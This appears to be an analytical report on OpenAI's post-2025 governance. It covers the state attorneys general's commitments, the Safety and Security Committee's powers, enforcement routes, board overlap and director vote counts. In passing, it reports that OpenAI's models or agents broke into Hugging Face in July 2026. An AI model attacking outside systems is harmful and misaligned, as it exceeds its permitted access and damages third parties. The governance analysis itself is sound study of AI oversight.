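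That is a reasonable answer to a question about research, but it doesn't address the need for oversight staff. Airlines employ their own safety engineers, but inspectors still need people who can check those engineers' work. Taylor's description is also hard to reconcile with the agreements, which make the nonprofit's committee responsible for reviewing safety across the company and let it block a release.

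The California agreement does not require dedicated staff for the committee, though some critics believe it does. The nearest provision is paragraph 13, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the personnel and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. Not For Private Gain classed the company as potentially noncompliant with that paragraph, partly because the committee appeared to have no staff of its own. The lack of staff would be a breach only if the Foundation reasonably needed them and the company failed to provide them.

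Paragraph 13 also lets the Foundation's board settle any dispute about what the Foundation needs. If the committee asked for ten engineers and the company offered two, the Foundation's directors could insist on ten. They could also afford to hire outside staff, since the Foundation planned in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Altman can't veto either step, so the apparent lack of staff is probably the directors' choice more than his.

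Not For Private Gain also raised a concern about the members' incentives. The Foundation's warrant rewards a large rise in the share price over 15 years, which might make the committee favor speed. This incentive seems weak for a single release, because a three-month delay is less than 2% of that period. It would be stronger for a policy that slowed the company for years.

### The committee before and after October 2025

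Kolter was largely right that the agreements preserved existing powers, but they did change how the committee holds those powers.

| | September 2024 to October 2025 | After the recapitalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of its authority | A resolution of the nonprofit's board | The same resolution, a contract with the company, and commitments to two states |
| Stopping a release | Could delay one, "along with the full board" | Can require mitigations or a halt, even within the risk thresholds |
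| Parent board's power over the company | Managed it through a subsidiary | Appoints and can remove its directors |
| Chair | Kolter, by the board's choice | Must be a director with no seat on the company's board |
| Access to the company's board | No separate board to observe | Kolter may attend and receives its information |
| Reducing its authority | The nonprofit's board could do so | The board must first notify California of any material change |

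The committee may have gained some independence from the full board. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. Altman sat on the full board, so he would have had a vote if the power was shared. Paragraph 11 names only the committee. The unpublished resolution of 2024 may already have let the committee act alone, in which case Paragraph 11 only made that authority public.

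The committee became more important because the nonprofit lost direct management of the company. The Foundation's board can no longer stop a training run by its own vote, so it is harder for the board to intervene where the committee lacks authority.

The California agreement protects the committee's powers better than its membership. The Foundation must notify Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority, but paragraph 11 does not mention replacing its members. Only the chair is barred from serving on the company's board. The agreement requires the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees to consist solely of independent directors, but does not require this of the Safety and Security Committee.

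Unless the unpublished resolution forbids it, the Foundation's board could put Altman back on the committee as an ordinary member. In October 2025, three of the committee's four members served on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the committee votes by majority, as committees of Delaware boards ordinarily do, those three could approve a release that Kolter opposed, even without Altman.

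## What the two attorneys general obtained and how they can enforce it

If the Foundation's directors let the company ignore the Safety and Security Committee, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be the main outsiders with a legal right to object. In October 2025, both obtained commitments that make it easier to object. The commitments are nearly identical, but California's are in a signed contract, while Delaware's are attached to a statement that it would not oppose the recapitalization.

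### California's contract

California Attorney General Bonta, acting for the people of California, made the agreement with OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. He relied on his supervisory powers under the state's law on charitable trustees.

Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization, and OpenAI gave 21 numbered paragraphs of commitments in return. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the whole list, so any argument that some of the commitments only described OpenAI's plans at the time would probably be weak. OpenAI might base that argument on the agreement's label for them, "Representations", which is the legal term for statements that persuade someone to enter a deal.

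Bonta's promise was also conditional. Under paragraph 22, it depended on OpenAI having given him complete information and on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit, and in paragraph 28 he reserved all his rights. If he later found that OpenAI had withheld something important, he could challenge the recapitalization itself. He would have a weaker basis for that challenge if OpenAI had made a promise honestly and broken it later, though he could still sue over the broken promise.

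Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and both sides accept its jurisdiction. OpenAI therefore can't avoid a suit over the agreement by arguing that the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. The choice of court doesn't determine which state's law applies. Paragraph 5 defines the Foundation directors' duties by Delaware law, so a California judge might have to decide what that law requires of them.

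The agreement has no expiry date, and paragraph 27 allows termination only with the written consent of both sides. Neither a later attorney general nor a later Foundation board can end it alone, but together they could end it without asking a judge or telling the public. States often avoid this weakness by filing a lawsuit and an agreed judgment on the same day. A judge then has to approve any change, and a company that breaks the terms has disobeyed a court. Bonta did not get such a judgment, so he would have to go to court to get an order against OpenAI.

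### Delaware's statement

Jennings titled her document "Statement of No Objection", and the Delaware Department of Justice described a decision not to object, conditional on OpenAI's commitments. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) instead calls this a settlement and refers to an agreement "to stay a nonprofit". Both descriptions are misleading, because "settlement" suggests a contract that ended a lawsuit, and the business had just become a for-profit corporation.

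Jennings obtained nearly everything Bonta did. Not For Private Gain, the critics' coalition, matched 17 of California's paragraphs to paragraphs in the Delaware statement, and the mission-only rule is worded almost identically in both. Judging by the numbering, Delaware left out only the two paragraphs about OpenAI's headquarters and the Foundation's charitable assets in California. The matched paragraphs cover regular meetings and public reports, which Jennings did not mention in her press release.

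Obsolete reported that both states made their consent depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court over a dispute. Two days after the announcement, the Financial Times published a warning from Jennings that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

Jennings can sue without a contract because Delaware law makes her the representative of the Foundation's beneficiaries. If the Foundation broke a commitment, she could accuse its directors of breaching their duties and use the commitment as evidence of what those duties required. Bonta can bring a simpler claim for breach of contract, in which he has to show what OpenAI promised and that it did not do it. In a case about directors' duties, a state has to show disloyalty or serious carelessness, and courts defer heavily to honest directors. Jennings could perhaps argue that her statement is a contract too, since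 OpenAI got her consent in exchange for its commitments, but OpenAI would have more grounds to dispute that claim than Bonta's.

### The commitments by type

The table sorts the commitments by what they do, with California's paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Type | Commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Powers held by people other than the chief executive | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors (2) and must approve six kinds of act (7). The Safety and Security Committee has an approval right (9) and can require mitigations or halt a release (11). Its chair can attend the company's board meetings (10). The Foundation can call on the company's staff and technology (13). Some seats go to nonprofit-only or independent directors (14–16). |
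| Duties to notify, meet or report | Publishing the OpenAI Charter (4); notice of changes to the committee's authority (11); annual public reports (17); regular meetings (18); 21 days' notice of major corporate changes (19), with paid experts to review them (20) |
| Restatements of existing law | The Foundation's directors must serve the mission with loyalty and care (5), and the Foundation must carry out its charitable purpose (6) |
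| Other promises about conduct | Headquarters in California (1); the same mission for both corporations (3); the mission-only rule (8); reducing risks to teenagers and others (12); training for overlapping directors (21) |

The signed promises that restate the Foundation directors' existing duties have some use, because they give Bonta a contract claim in addition to the charity-law claim he already had.

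Bonta presented the headquarters promise as a main achievement, but paragraph 1 makes it subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. Directors who decided that the mission required a move to Texas could argue that the agreement allowed it, though they would have to give Bonta notice first.

Paragraph 12 is also vague. In it, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and it could claim that almost any safety program keeps that promise. But the paragraph, which came after the two states' September 2025 letter about deaths linked to ChatGPT, lets Bonta raise such harm as a possible breach of OpenAI's promises as well as a consumer protection issue.

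### Twenty-one days' notice and no veto

Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

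The state has no veto. After 21 days, the Foundation may go ahead unless a court has stopped it. No paragraph describes a decision by Bonta's office or requires the Foundation to wait for one, although paragraph 20 mentions the costs of "making the determination", which suggests that the office has a decision to make.

Bonta's office can gain time by insisting on a complete notice. The 21 days begin only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the office can demand more information. If a merger notice left out the terms, Bonta could treat it as unfiled. OpenAI could challenge him in court, but its merger partner would have to wait, which gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate.

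Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge for an emergency order, but it is a short time to analyze the sale of a company as large as OpenAI. The 2025 investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

Paragraph 20 lets Bonta keep experts under contract so that they are ready when a notice arrives. The Foundation must reimburse their actual, reasonable costs. That money comes from the charity rather than directly from the company, but the amount would be trivial for the Foundation. More importantly, the paragraph covers only reviews of the four listed changes. If Bonta wanted an engineer to examine a model's safety tests, his office would have to find another way to pay for it.

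The list leaves out many decisions that could weaken the mission. Paragraph 19 does not require OpenAI to notify Bonta before releasing a model, replacing the chief executive or selling ordinary shares to the public. The paragraph also does not cover a change to the Foundation's own mission. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority but does not set a number of days.

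### Meetings and public reports

Under paragraph 18, senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress" toward the mission.

Bonta could already demand documents and sworn testimony from a charity, but an attorney general usually opens an investigation after something has gone wrong. These meetings take place without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Not For Private Gain suggested that this might produce more oversight in practice, even though the nonprofit, which the states supervise directly, now controls less of the business.

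The usefulness of the meetings depends heavily on whom OpenAI sends. The company's representatives will mostly be Altman's subordinates, and paragraph 18 does not require Altman to attend. It also doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are in the best position to know whether executives have resisted a safety demand. Bonta could invite Kolter, the committee's chair, and a refusal would look bad, but it would not breach paragraph 18.

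OpenAI and Bonta's office set the agenda together in advance, which helps both sides prepare but also gives the company's staff an early idea of the state's concerns. A state lawyer with little technical knowledge may not know which questions to add. Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, handled the 2025 negotiations for Jennings's office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Jennings's spokesman, Mat Marshall, told the newspaper that the state rarely intervenes at this level and that such cases usually concern nonprofit hospitals.

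The public gets only the reports that paragraph 17 requires the company to publish at least annually, which must "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This goes beyond Delaware law, which requires an ordinary public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years. The first report was due by about the end of October 2026.

The requirement is worded as if there will be progress to demonstrate. It does not list any topics or require an outside auditor, so OpenAI could fill the report with user numbers and examples of medical research. Not For Private Gain wanted the reports to explain how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties. OpenAI could leave that out and still argue it had met the requirement. Leaving out a known safety failure would be riskier, because the attorneys general could compare the report with what the company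 had told them in private.

### Services from the company and training for its directors

Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation a right to the company's help through a separate contract, a Support and Services Agreement. The help can include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and employees' time. The company cannot end the contract without the Foundation's written consent. Access to research and intellectual property must preserve their commercial value, so the company could refuse to let the Foundation publish a valuable method.

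The Foundation could use this right to do charitable work, such as giving medical researchers free access to a model, or to examine the company's technology. The text allows both uses because it covers whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. But only the Foundation's directors can decide to make a request. If they treat the Foundation as a grantmaker, they will ask Altman for software and staff time but not to examine the company's technology.

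Paragraph 21 addresses the directors' divided loyalties by requiring everyone who sits on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers who specialize in corporate and nonprofit governance.

The compliance officer is an odd choice to explain when a director should oppose the company, because the officer works for the company and Altman is its chief executive. The outside lawyers may correct for this, but the paragraph does not give the Foundation or the states the right to choose them. Training can also only tell directors what their duties are. A director who knows that the charity comes first may still not want to overrule colleagues with whom she approved the same product a week earlier.

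The paragraph also simplifies the law. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is true of their work for the Foundation and, under the mission-only rule, of the company's safety decisions. On other company business, the same directors must consider stockholders' interests, so an accurate course would have to cover both cases.

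### Publishing the Charter and following it

The two states described OpenAI's duty under the Charter differently. Paragraph 4 of the California agreement requires the company to "publish" the Charter, which it describes as containing the principles the company will use to pursue the mission. Delaware Attorney General Jennings announced that the company had committed to using those principles.

The difference would matter if another developer came close to AGI and OpenAI broke the Charter's promise to stop competing with that developer and start helping it. OpenAI could argue to Bonta that it had met paragraph 4's requirement by keeping the Charter on its website. He would answer that OpenAI had also represented that it would follow the Charter's principles. Judging by the wording of her announcement, Jennings could object directly to the company's behavior.

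However, Delaware's text may not be stronger than California's. Not For Private Gain quotes one phrase about the Charter's principles and cites both states' documents for it, so Delaware's announcement may paraphrase a clause much like California's. Either way, people could disagree about how the Charter's promise applies, because it depends on whether a rival shares OpenAI's values and how near it is to AGI. A court would probably hesitate to decide either question for the directors.

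### A hypothetical breach

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee tells the company to add a safeguard to a new model before release. The company releases the model without it, and the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, does nothing.

If OpenAI ignored the committee, Kolter and the other members would probably know at once, but the agreement does not require them to tell either attorney general. Bonta could argue that ignoring the committee changed its authority, which would have required advance notice. OpenAI would reply that it had disobeyed the committee without changing its authority. The next quarterly meeting might be almost three months away and might not cover the subject. An employee or a journalist would probably make the matter public sooner.

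Bonta's office could improve its chances of learning about a breach by asking at every meeting whether the company had refused or delayed anything the committee required. Executives would then have to disclose the breach or mislead a law enforcement agency, and most would hesitate to mislead one for the sake of a product launch.

The Foundation could sue the company under the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but in this example its board does not want to. Kolter might be able to sue as a Foundation director, but he would be litigating against his colleagues. Bonta could sue in San Francisco. The agreement groups the nonprofit's subsidiaries under the name "OpenAI" but defines only the attorney general and the nonprofit as parties, so his clearest target would be the Foundation, for failing to use its control over the company. Jennings would most likely go to Delaware's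 Court of Chancery, which specializes in disputes about directors' duties.

Ordinary citizens have no claim under either document. In May 2025, the federal judge dismissed the claims Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf because Musk had no standing. Tong reported that Bonta's office had already refused to let him sue in the state's name, in part because he seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes.

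The agreement sets no fine for a breach and no formula for damages. California would struggle to win damages because it would have to show that it had lost money. Bonta would instead ask for an injunction ordering the Foundation to enforce the committee's decision, and perhaps for an emergency order while the case continued. OpenAI would face a financial penalty only if it disobeyed a court order, in which case the judge could fine it for contempt.

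A court order would also come late, possibly after millions of people had used the model, and could not reverse any harm already done. The threat of a suit works better against changes that OpenAI must announce in advance, such as a merger, than against a model release, which it can carry out in an afternoon.

Bonta might try to remove directors for a deliberate or repeated breach. OpenAI (2026) described this power in a court filing against Musk, who had asked for Altman's removal from the nonprofit's board. Its lawyers wrote that under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. They pointed out that California's attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited, which were about veterans' charities.

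OpenAI argued only that Musk lacked this right, and it could still deny that the section applies to a Delaware charity. If the section does apply, Bonta could ask a judge to remove Altman from the Foundation's board. Altman would remain the company's chief executive unless its directors dismissed him.

The most drastic remedy would be to undo the recapitalization. In the same filing, OpenAI argued that this would "unsettle the expectations of numerous parties" who had relied on a deal that closed six months earlier. OpenAI would surely make the same argument against a state, and each new funding round adds investors whom a reversal could hurt. The attorneys general had their greatest bargaining power before closing, when OpenAI needed their consent to satisfy its investors.

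Altman is not personally a party to the California agreement. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel, signed it for OpenAI, and Kolter is the only person from OpenAI named in the commitments. Altman's duties to the charity as one of its directors predate October 2025. If a judge issued an injunction against the Foundation, its directors would have to obey it once they knew of it, and Altman could be in contempt if he helped the Foundation defy it. Until a judge does so, the agreement can put pressure on him only through the two boards.

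Whether a state acts also depends on its interests, and neither state wants to drive OpenAI away. The California agreement opens with a long passage about the jobs OpenAI provides in the state and the more than $1 billion it adds to the economy each year. Delaware's governor said he was proud that OpenAI would continue to call Delaware home.

### Reactions in October and November 2025

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever made the for-profit follow its values. He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the business behind it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Public Citizen had earlier urged the states, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, to reject a plan to give the nonprofit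 a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

Weissman's "no evidence" goes too far, because the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But the board reversed itself within days, which supports his larger point. The October 2025 documents could not have proved him wrong, because they mostly give rights to directors who had shown no sign of wanting to use those rights against the company.

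Experts and advocates who spoke to the news site CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* focused on the overlap between the boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" and feared that other startups would copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. Her coalition had wanted Bonta to follow the example of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity thought the for-profit still dominated the nonprofit and that nothing meaningful had changed.

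Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but he could not tell whether it would matter without knowing who would sit on it and how close they would be to the company. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would keep the Foundation independent and got no reply.

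Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is hard to accept after reviews that lasted more than a year. His point about the legal effect is better, because Bonta and OpenAI agreed in paragraph 23 that their deal would not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, so it did not declare OpenAI's past conduct lawful.

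OpenAI responded to Musk in November by arguing that he was trying to "usurp" the states' authority (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*). In its April 2026 filing, OpenAI added that a court injunction supervising the company would displace the attorneys general, who still had jurisdiction over the nonprofit. These arguments helped OpenAI against Musk, but they would make it awkward for the company to claim later that the two states have little power over it.

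The attorneys general defended the deal as a way to keep safety ahead of profit and the nonprofit in charge. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, said it would protect Americans better while leaving OpenAI flexible enough to compete, according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked seeing a public benefit corporation used this way.

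Not For Private Gain's assessment carries more weight because the coalition had fought the restructuring and had no reason to flatter the states. It still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" over the first plan, which would have left the states almost no way to use charity law to police the business. The final deal lets them act if the Foundation's directors retain company directors who undermine the mission, or if the safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

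Todor Markov, another former employee, also found the result better than he had expected. He told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap between the boards, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty. That is the best answer to Weissman, but it depends on the states finding out what the directors did. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general not to take OpenAI's word that it is complying. The California agreement doesn't require the safety committee to record its reasons, so Bonta's office would have to ask for such records.

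## November 2025 to autumn 2026: who sits on the two boards

Most of the rights the two states secured belong to the Foundation's directors, and nine of those eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

The Foundation had nine directors when the recapitalization closed in October 2025, and all of them except Zico Kolter joined the company's board. One of the nine, Larry Summers, left soon afterwards. A chart of OpenAI's leaders that The Information updated on 26 November 2025 shows only the other eight. Three people joined in 2026, and by early November OpenAI listed these eleven:

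| Foundation director | Joined | Background | Role at the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Co-founder of the software company Sierra | Chair |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before November 2023 | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
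| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | Non-voting observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | By October 2025 | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director |
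| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher | Non-voting observer |

D'Angelo is the only one of the eleven who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### The appointments of July and September 2026

Vélez and Vince joined both boards on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, most of them in Latin America. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including a period as chief risk officer. Quartz (2026) linked their appointments to OpenAI's plans for a public offering.

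Their experience is useful to a company that may soon sell shares to the public, but it is less clear why they also needed seats on the charity's board. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation cited their philanthropy in health care, education and the arts but did not mention any background in AI safety. Neither state's agreement requires the company's directors to sit on the Foundation's board, so OpenAI could have appointed them to the company's board alone.

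Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned of a real risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future. He also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

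The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano as a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer at the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards, which would mean he is not a nonprofit-only director. The Foundation's announcement is the better source for its own appointment.

As an observer, Christiano can follow the company's board without owing its stockholders a director's duties. The California agreement guarantees that access only to the committee's chair, Kolter, so Christiano's depends on OpenAI's willingness to grant it.

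Christiano also works for the federal government, as a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has evaluated advanced models there, including capabilities that bear on national security. He will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from evaluating any company's models. The announcement does not mention any recusal at OpenAI.

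If nobody else has joined or left the committee, it now has five members. Three of them, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sit on both boards and could still outvote Kolter and Christiano. But Kolter previously needed two of those three to win a vote, and with Christiano's support he now needs only one.

### Whether a new director satisfies both states

Both states required the Foundation to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board by 28 October 2026, one year after the recapitalization, but they worded the requirement differently. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that description.

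Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means current when the deadline arrives, but not if it means current when the parties signed in October 2025. If the signing date applies, one of the directors who then sat on both boards would have had to leave the company's board, and none of those still on the Foundation's board has done so.

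The text gives some support to the strict reading. Paragraph 3 refers to the mission "as currently codified" and paragraph 9 to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and both phrases describe the situation in October 2025. OpenAI also promised on its structure page that a second director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. "Transition" fits someone who leaves the company's board better than someone who was never on it.

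The purpose of the clause supports the looser reading. The states wanted another director who could judge the company without helping to run it, and a newcomer can arguably do that better than a longtime director who approved the company's plans. The two offices also worked together on the review, so they probably did not intend for an appointment to satisfy one office's agreement and breach the other's.

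Critics of OpenAI have not insisted on the word "current" either. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), written before Christiano's appointment, left it out of its summary of paragraph 14 and urged OpenAI to "promptly name" a second nonprofit-only director. A judge would probably accept Christiano as that second director. If "current" is read strictly, one more director would have to leave the company's board, and the Foundation's board of eleven would then have three nonprofit-only directors.

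Neither clause specifies how long the second director must stay.

### Counting the votes to replace the company's directors

If several directors wanted to dismiss Altman as chief executive but too few of the company's directors agreed, the Foundation would have to replace some of the company's directors to remove him. The number of votes needed depends on the rules of both boards.

The company's rule for dismissing its chief executive may be unusually strict. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the company's October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce news site, relied on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, so the bylaws themselves would be a better source. If the report is right, six of the company's eight non-employee directors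 would have to agree to dismiss Altman, and three could block his dismissal. At the chipmaker Nvidia, a simple majority, six of eleven directors, can dismiss the chief executive, according to Mint's *Do Nvidia bylaws allow its board to remove Jensen Huang*.

The Foundation's current bylaws do not seem to be public. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes the bylaws of January 2016. OpenAI must have amended them since, because they allow no more than seven directors. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Delaware law sets the same rules by default, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that the state's corporation statute applies to nonprofits largely as it does to businesses. The current bylaws may therefore have similar voting rules, though the Foundation could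 have raised the threshold.

Replacing company directors takes six votes when all eleven directors are present. It still takes six if Altman abstains, because the rule counts everyone present, or if he is the only one absent, because a majority of ten is also six. If Kolter and Christiano are in favor and Altman does not vote with them, they need four of the other eight directors.

The following table combines the two boards' rules. It assumes that Kolter and Christiano favor dismissal and that Altman opposes it.

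| Non-employee company directors in favor, out of 8 | Can the company's board dismiss Altman? (6 needed) | Votes at the Foundation | Can the Foundation replace company directors? (6 needed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Yes | 8 | Yes, but it has no need to |
| 5 | No | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | No | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 5 | No |

The Foundation would not have to remove the whole company board to get Altman dismissed. If four of the eight non-employee directors favored dismissal, the Foundation could remove two of their opponents and leave the seats empty, making the four two-thirds of the remaining six. If five were in favor, removing one opponent would be enough. The supermajority rule, if it exists, therefore protects Altman less than it seems to, as long as the Foundation can change the company's board by a simple majority.

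Before Christiano joined, on a board of ten with Altman present, Kolter would have needed votes from five of the eight non-employee directors who also sit on the company's board. He and Christiano now need four, so replacing anyone would still require at least half of those eight to vote against some of their colleagues at the company.

The 2016 bylaws let any two directors call a special meeting, so Kolter and Christiano could force the question onto the agenda. But every director, including Altman, must receive 48 hours' notice, and Altman's supporters needed only a few days to reverse his dismissal in 2023. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, and Altman could refuse.

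Those bylaws also provided a faster way to remove a director. The directors were also the nonprofit's "members", and a majority of members could remove a director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. If that provision survives, six directors could remove Altman, Kolter or Christiano from the Foundation's board this way, although Altman would still be chief executive of the company. The members also elected new directors, so if that rule still applies, Altman would have a vote on who joins the board that supervises him.

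The 2016 bylaws do not require Altman to recuse himself. Their section on conflicts covers contracts and transactions, and it lets directors with a conflict count toward the quorum. The bylaws also require directors to follow a separate conflict-of-interest policy, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not disclosed its details. A broad recusal rule would cause problems because the eight other overlapping directors would be voting on their own seats or their colleagues'. If they all withdrew, only Kolter and Christiano could vote.

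The old bylaws provided something close to that for contracts between the Foundation and the company. The bylaws protected a deal with an organization that shared directors with the nonprofit if a majority of the "disinterested directors" approved it, even when those directors were fewer than a quorum. On a strict view, only Kolter and Christiano are disinterested today. But a contract could also stand if it was fair to the nonprofit, so their approval would be helpful but not essential.

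### Can overlapping boards supervise themselves?

Critics have argued since the deal closed that the two boards are too similar for one to control the other. Transformer described them as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. If the company's board approves a risky launch, the Foundation's board is supposed to ask whether that was a mistake, but nine of its eleven members would have taken part in the decision, read the same papers from management and heard the same arguments. To find fault, they would have to criticize themselves, perhaps with legal consequences.

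Directors who sit on both boards also have different duties on each outside safety and security. A director who has decided on the company's board that a decision properly balances the mission with stockholders' interests is unlikely to conclude on the nonprofit's board that the same decision is wrong for the mission.

OpenAI says on its page that the directors overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that its mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together". There is a decent case for this. The board of 2023 learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and a Foundation board made up only of outsiders might know even less. Directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans before it carries them out. Separate company directors might also come to see themselves as representing investors and treat the Foundation as an obstacle. That conflict is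 less likely when the same people apply the same mission on both boards.

The overlap also preserves part of the old arrangement, in which a single board ran everything. But that board's directors did not owe investors the duties that the company's directors now owe stockholders.

Observers can also carry information between the boards, which weakens the information argument for shared directors. If observer status gives Kolter enough information to chair the safety committee, it should be enough for most of his colleagues. A few shared directors may still be useful, since a director who votes on the budget probably understands it better than an observer does, but that hardly justifies nine out of eleven.

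At OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). On paper the OpenAI Foundation has more power, because it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, but the trust's separation from the board it appoints may be an advantage. Power is also concentrated at Anthropic, where the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

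Most outside observers doubt that OpenAI's directors would dismiss Altman again. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) argued that the nonprofit could in theory do so, but that its board was now "much more tightly under his control". Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, also saw little chance of another dismissal. However, she thought the new directors were pressing the company harder for investor returns and might push Altman to restrain his spending. If she is right, the directors are willing to constrain him, but more to benefit stockholders than to serve the mission.

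In October 2026, a year after the deal, an advocacy group graded OpenAI in its *OpenAI Report Card*. On board governance, the group concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It accepted Christiano's appointment as compliance but complained that the appointment came "at the last minute" and looked like public relations after the Hugging Face attack. The group had told Bonta in May that the board structure did not sufficiently safeguard independent oversight.

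The first half of its verdict is sound, because two of the eleven directors are nonprofit-only, as Delaware's wording requires and California's probably does. The complaint about timing is less persuasive, because OpenAI made the appointment seven weeks before the deadline and needed a second nonprofit-only director whether or not its agents had attacked anyone. As for the intent, the states could have demanded a majority of nonprofit-only directors but settled for two, so the Foundation's lack of independence is due at least as much to the agreements as to OpenAI's compliance with them.

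### Who decides that a director is independent

Paragraph 15 of the California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, which means at least five on a board of nine. Independent directors may not be employees or members of management. They also may not have any relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The company's directors therefore decide whether one another's relationships and interests meet this test. Paragraph 15 does not exclude Altman from that decision, and it gives the Foundation and Bonta's office no role in it.

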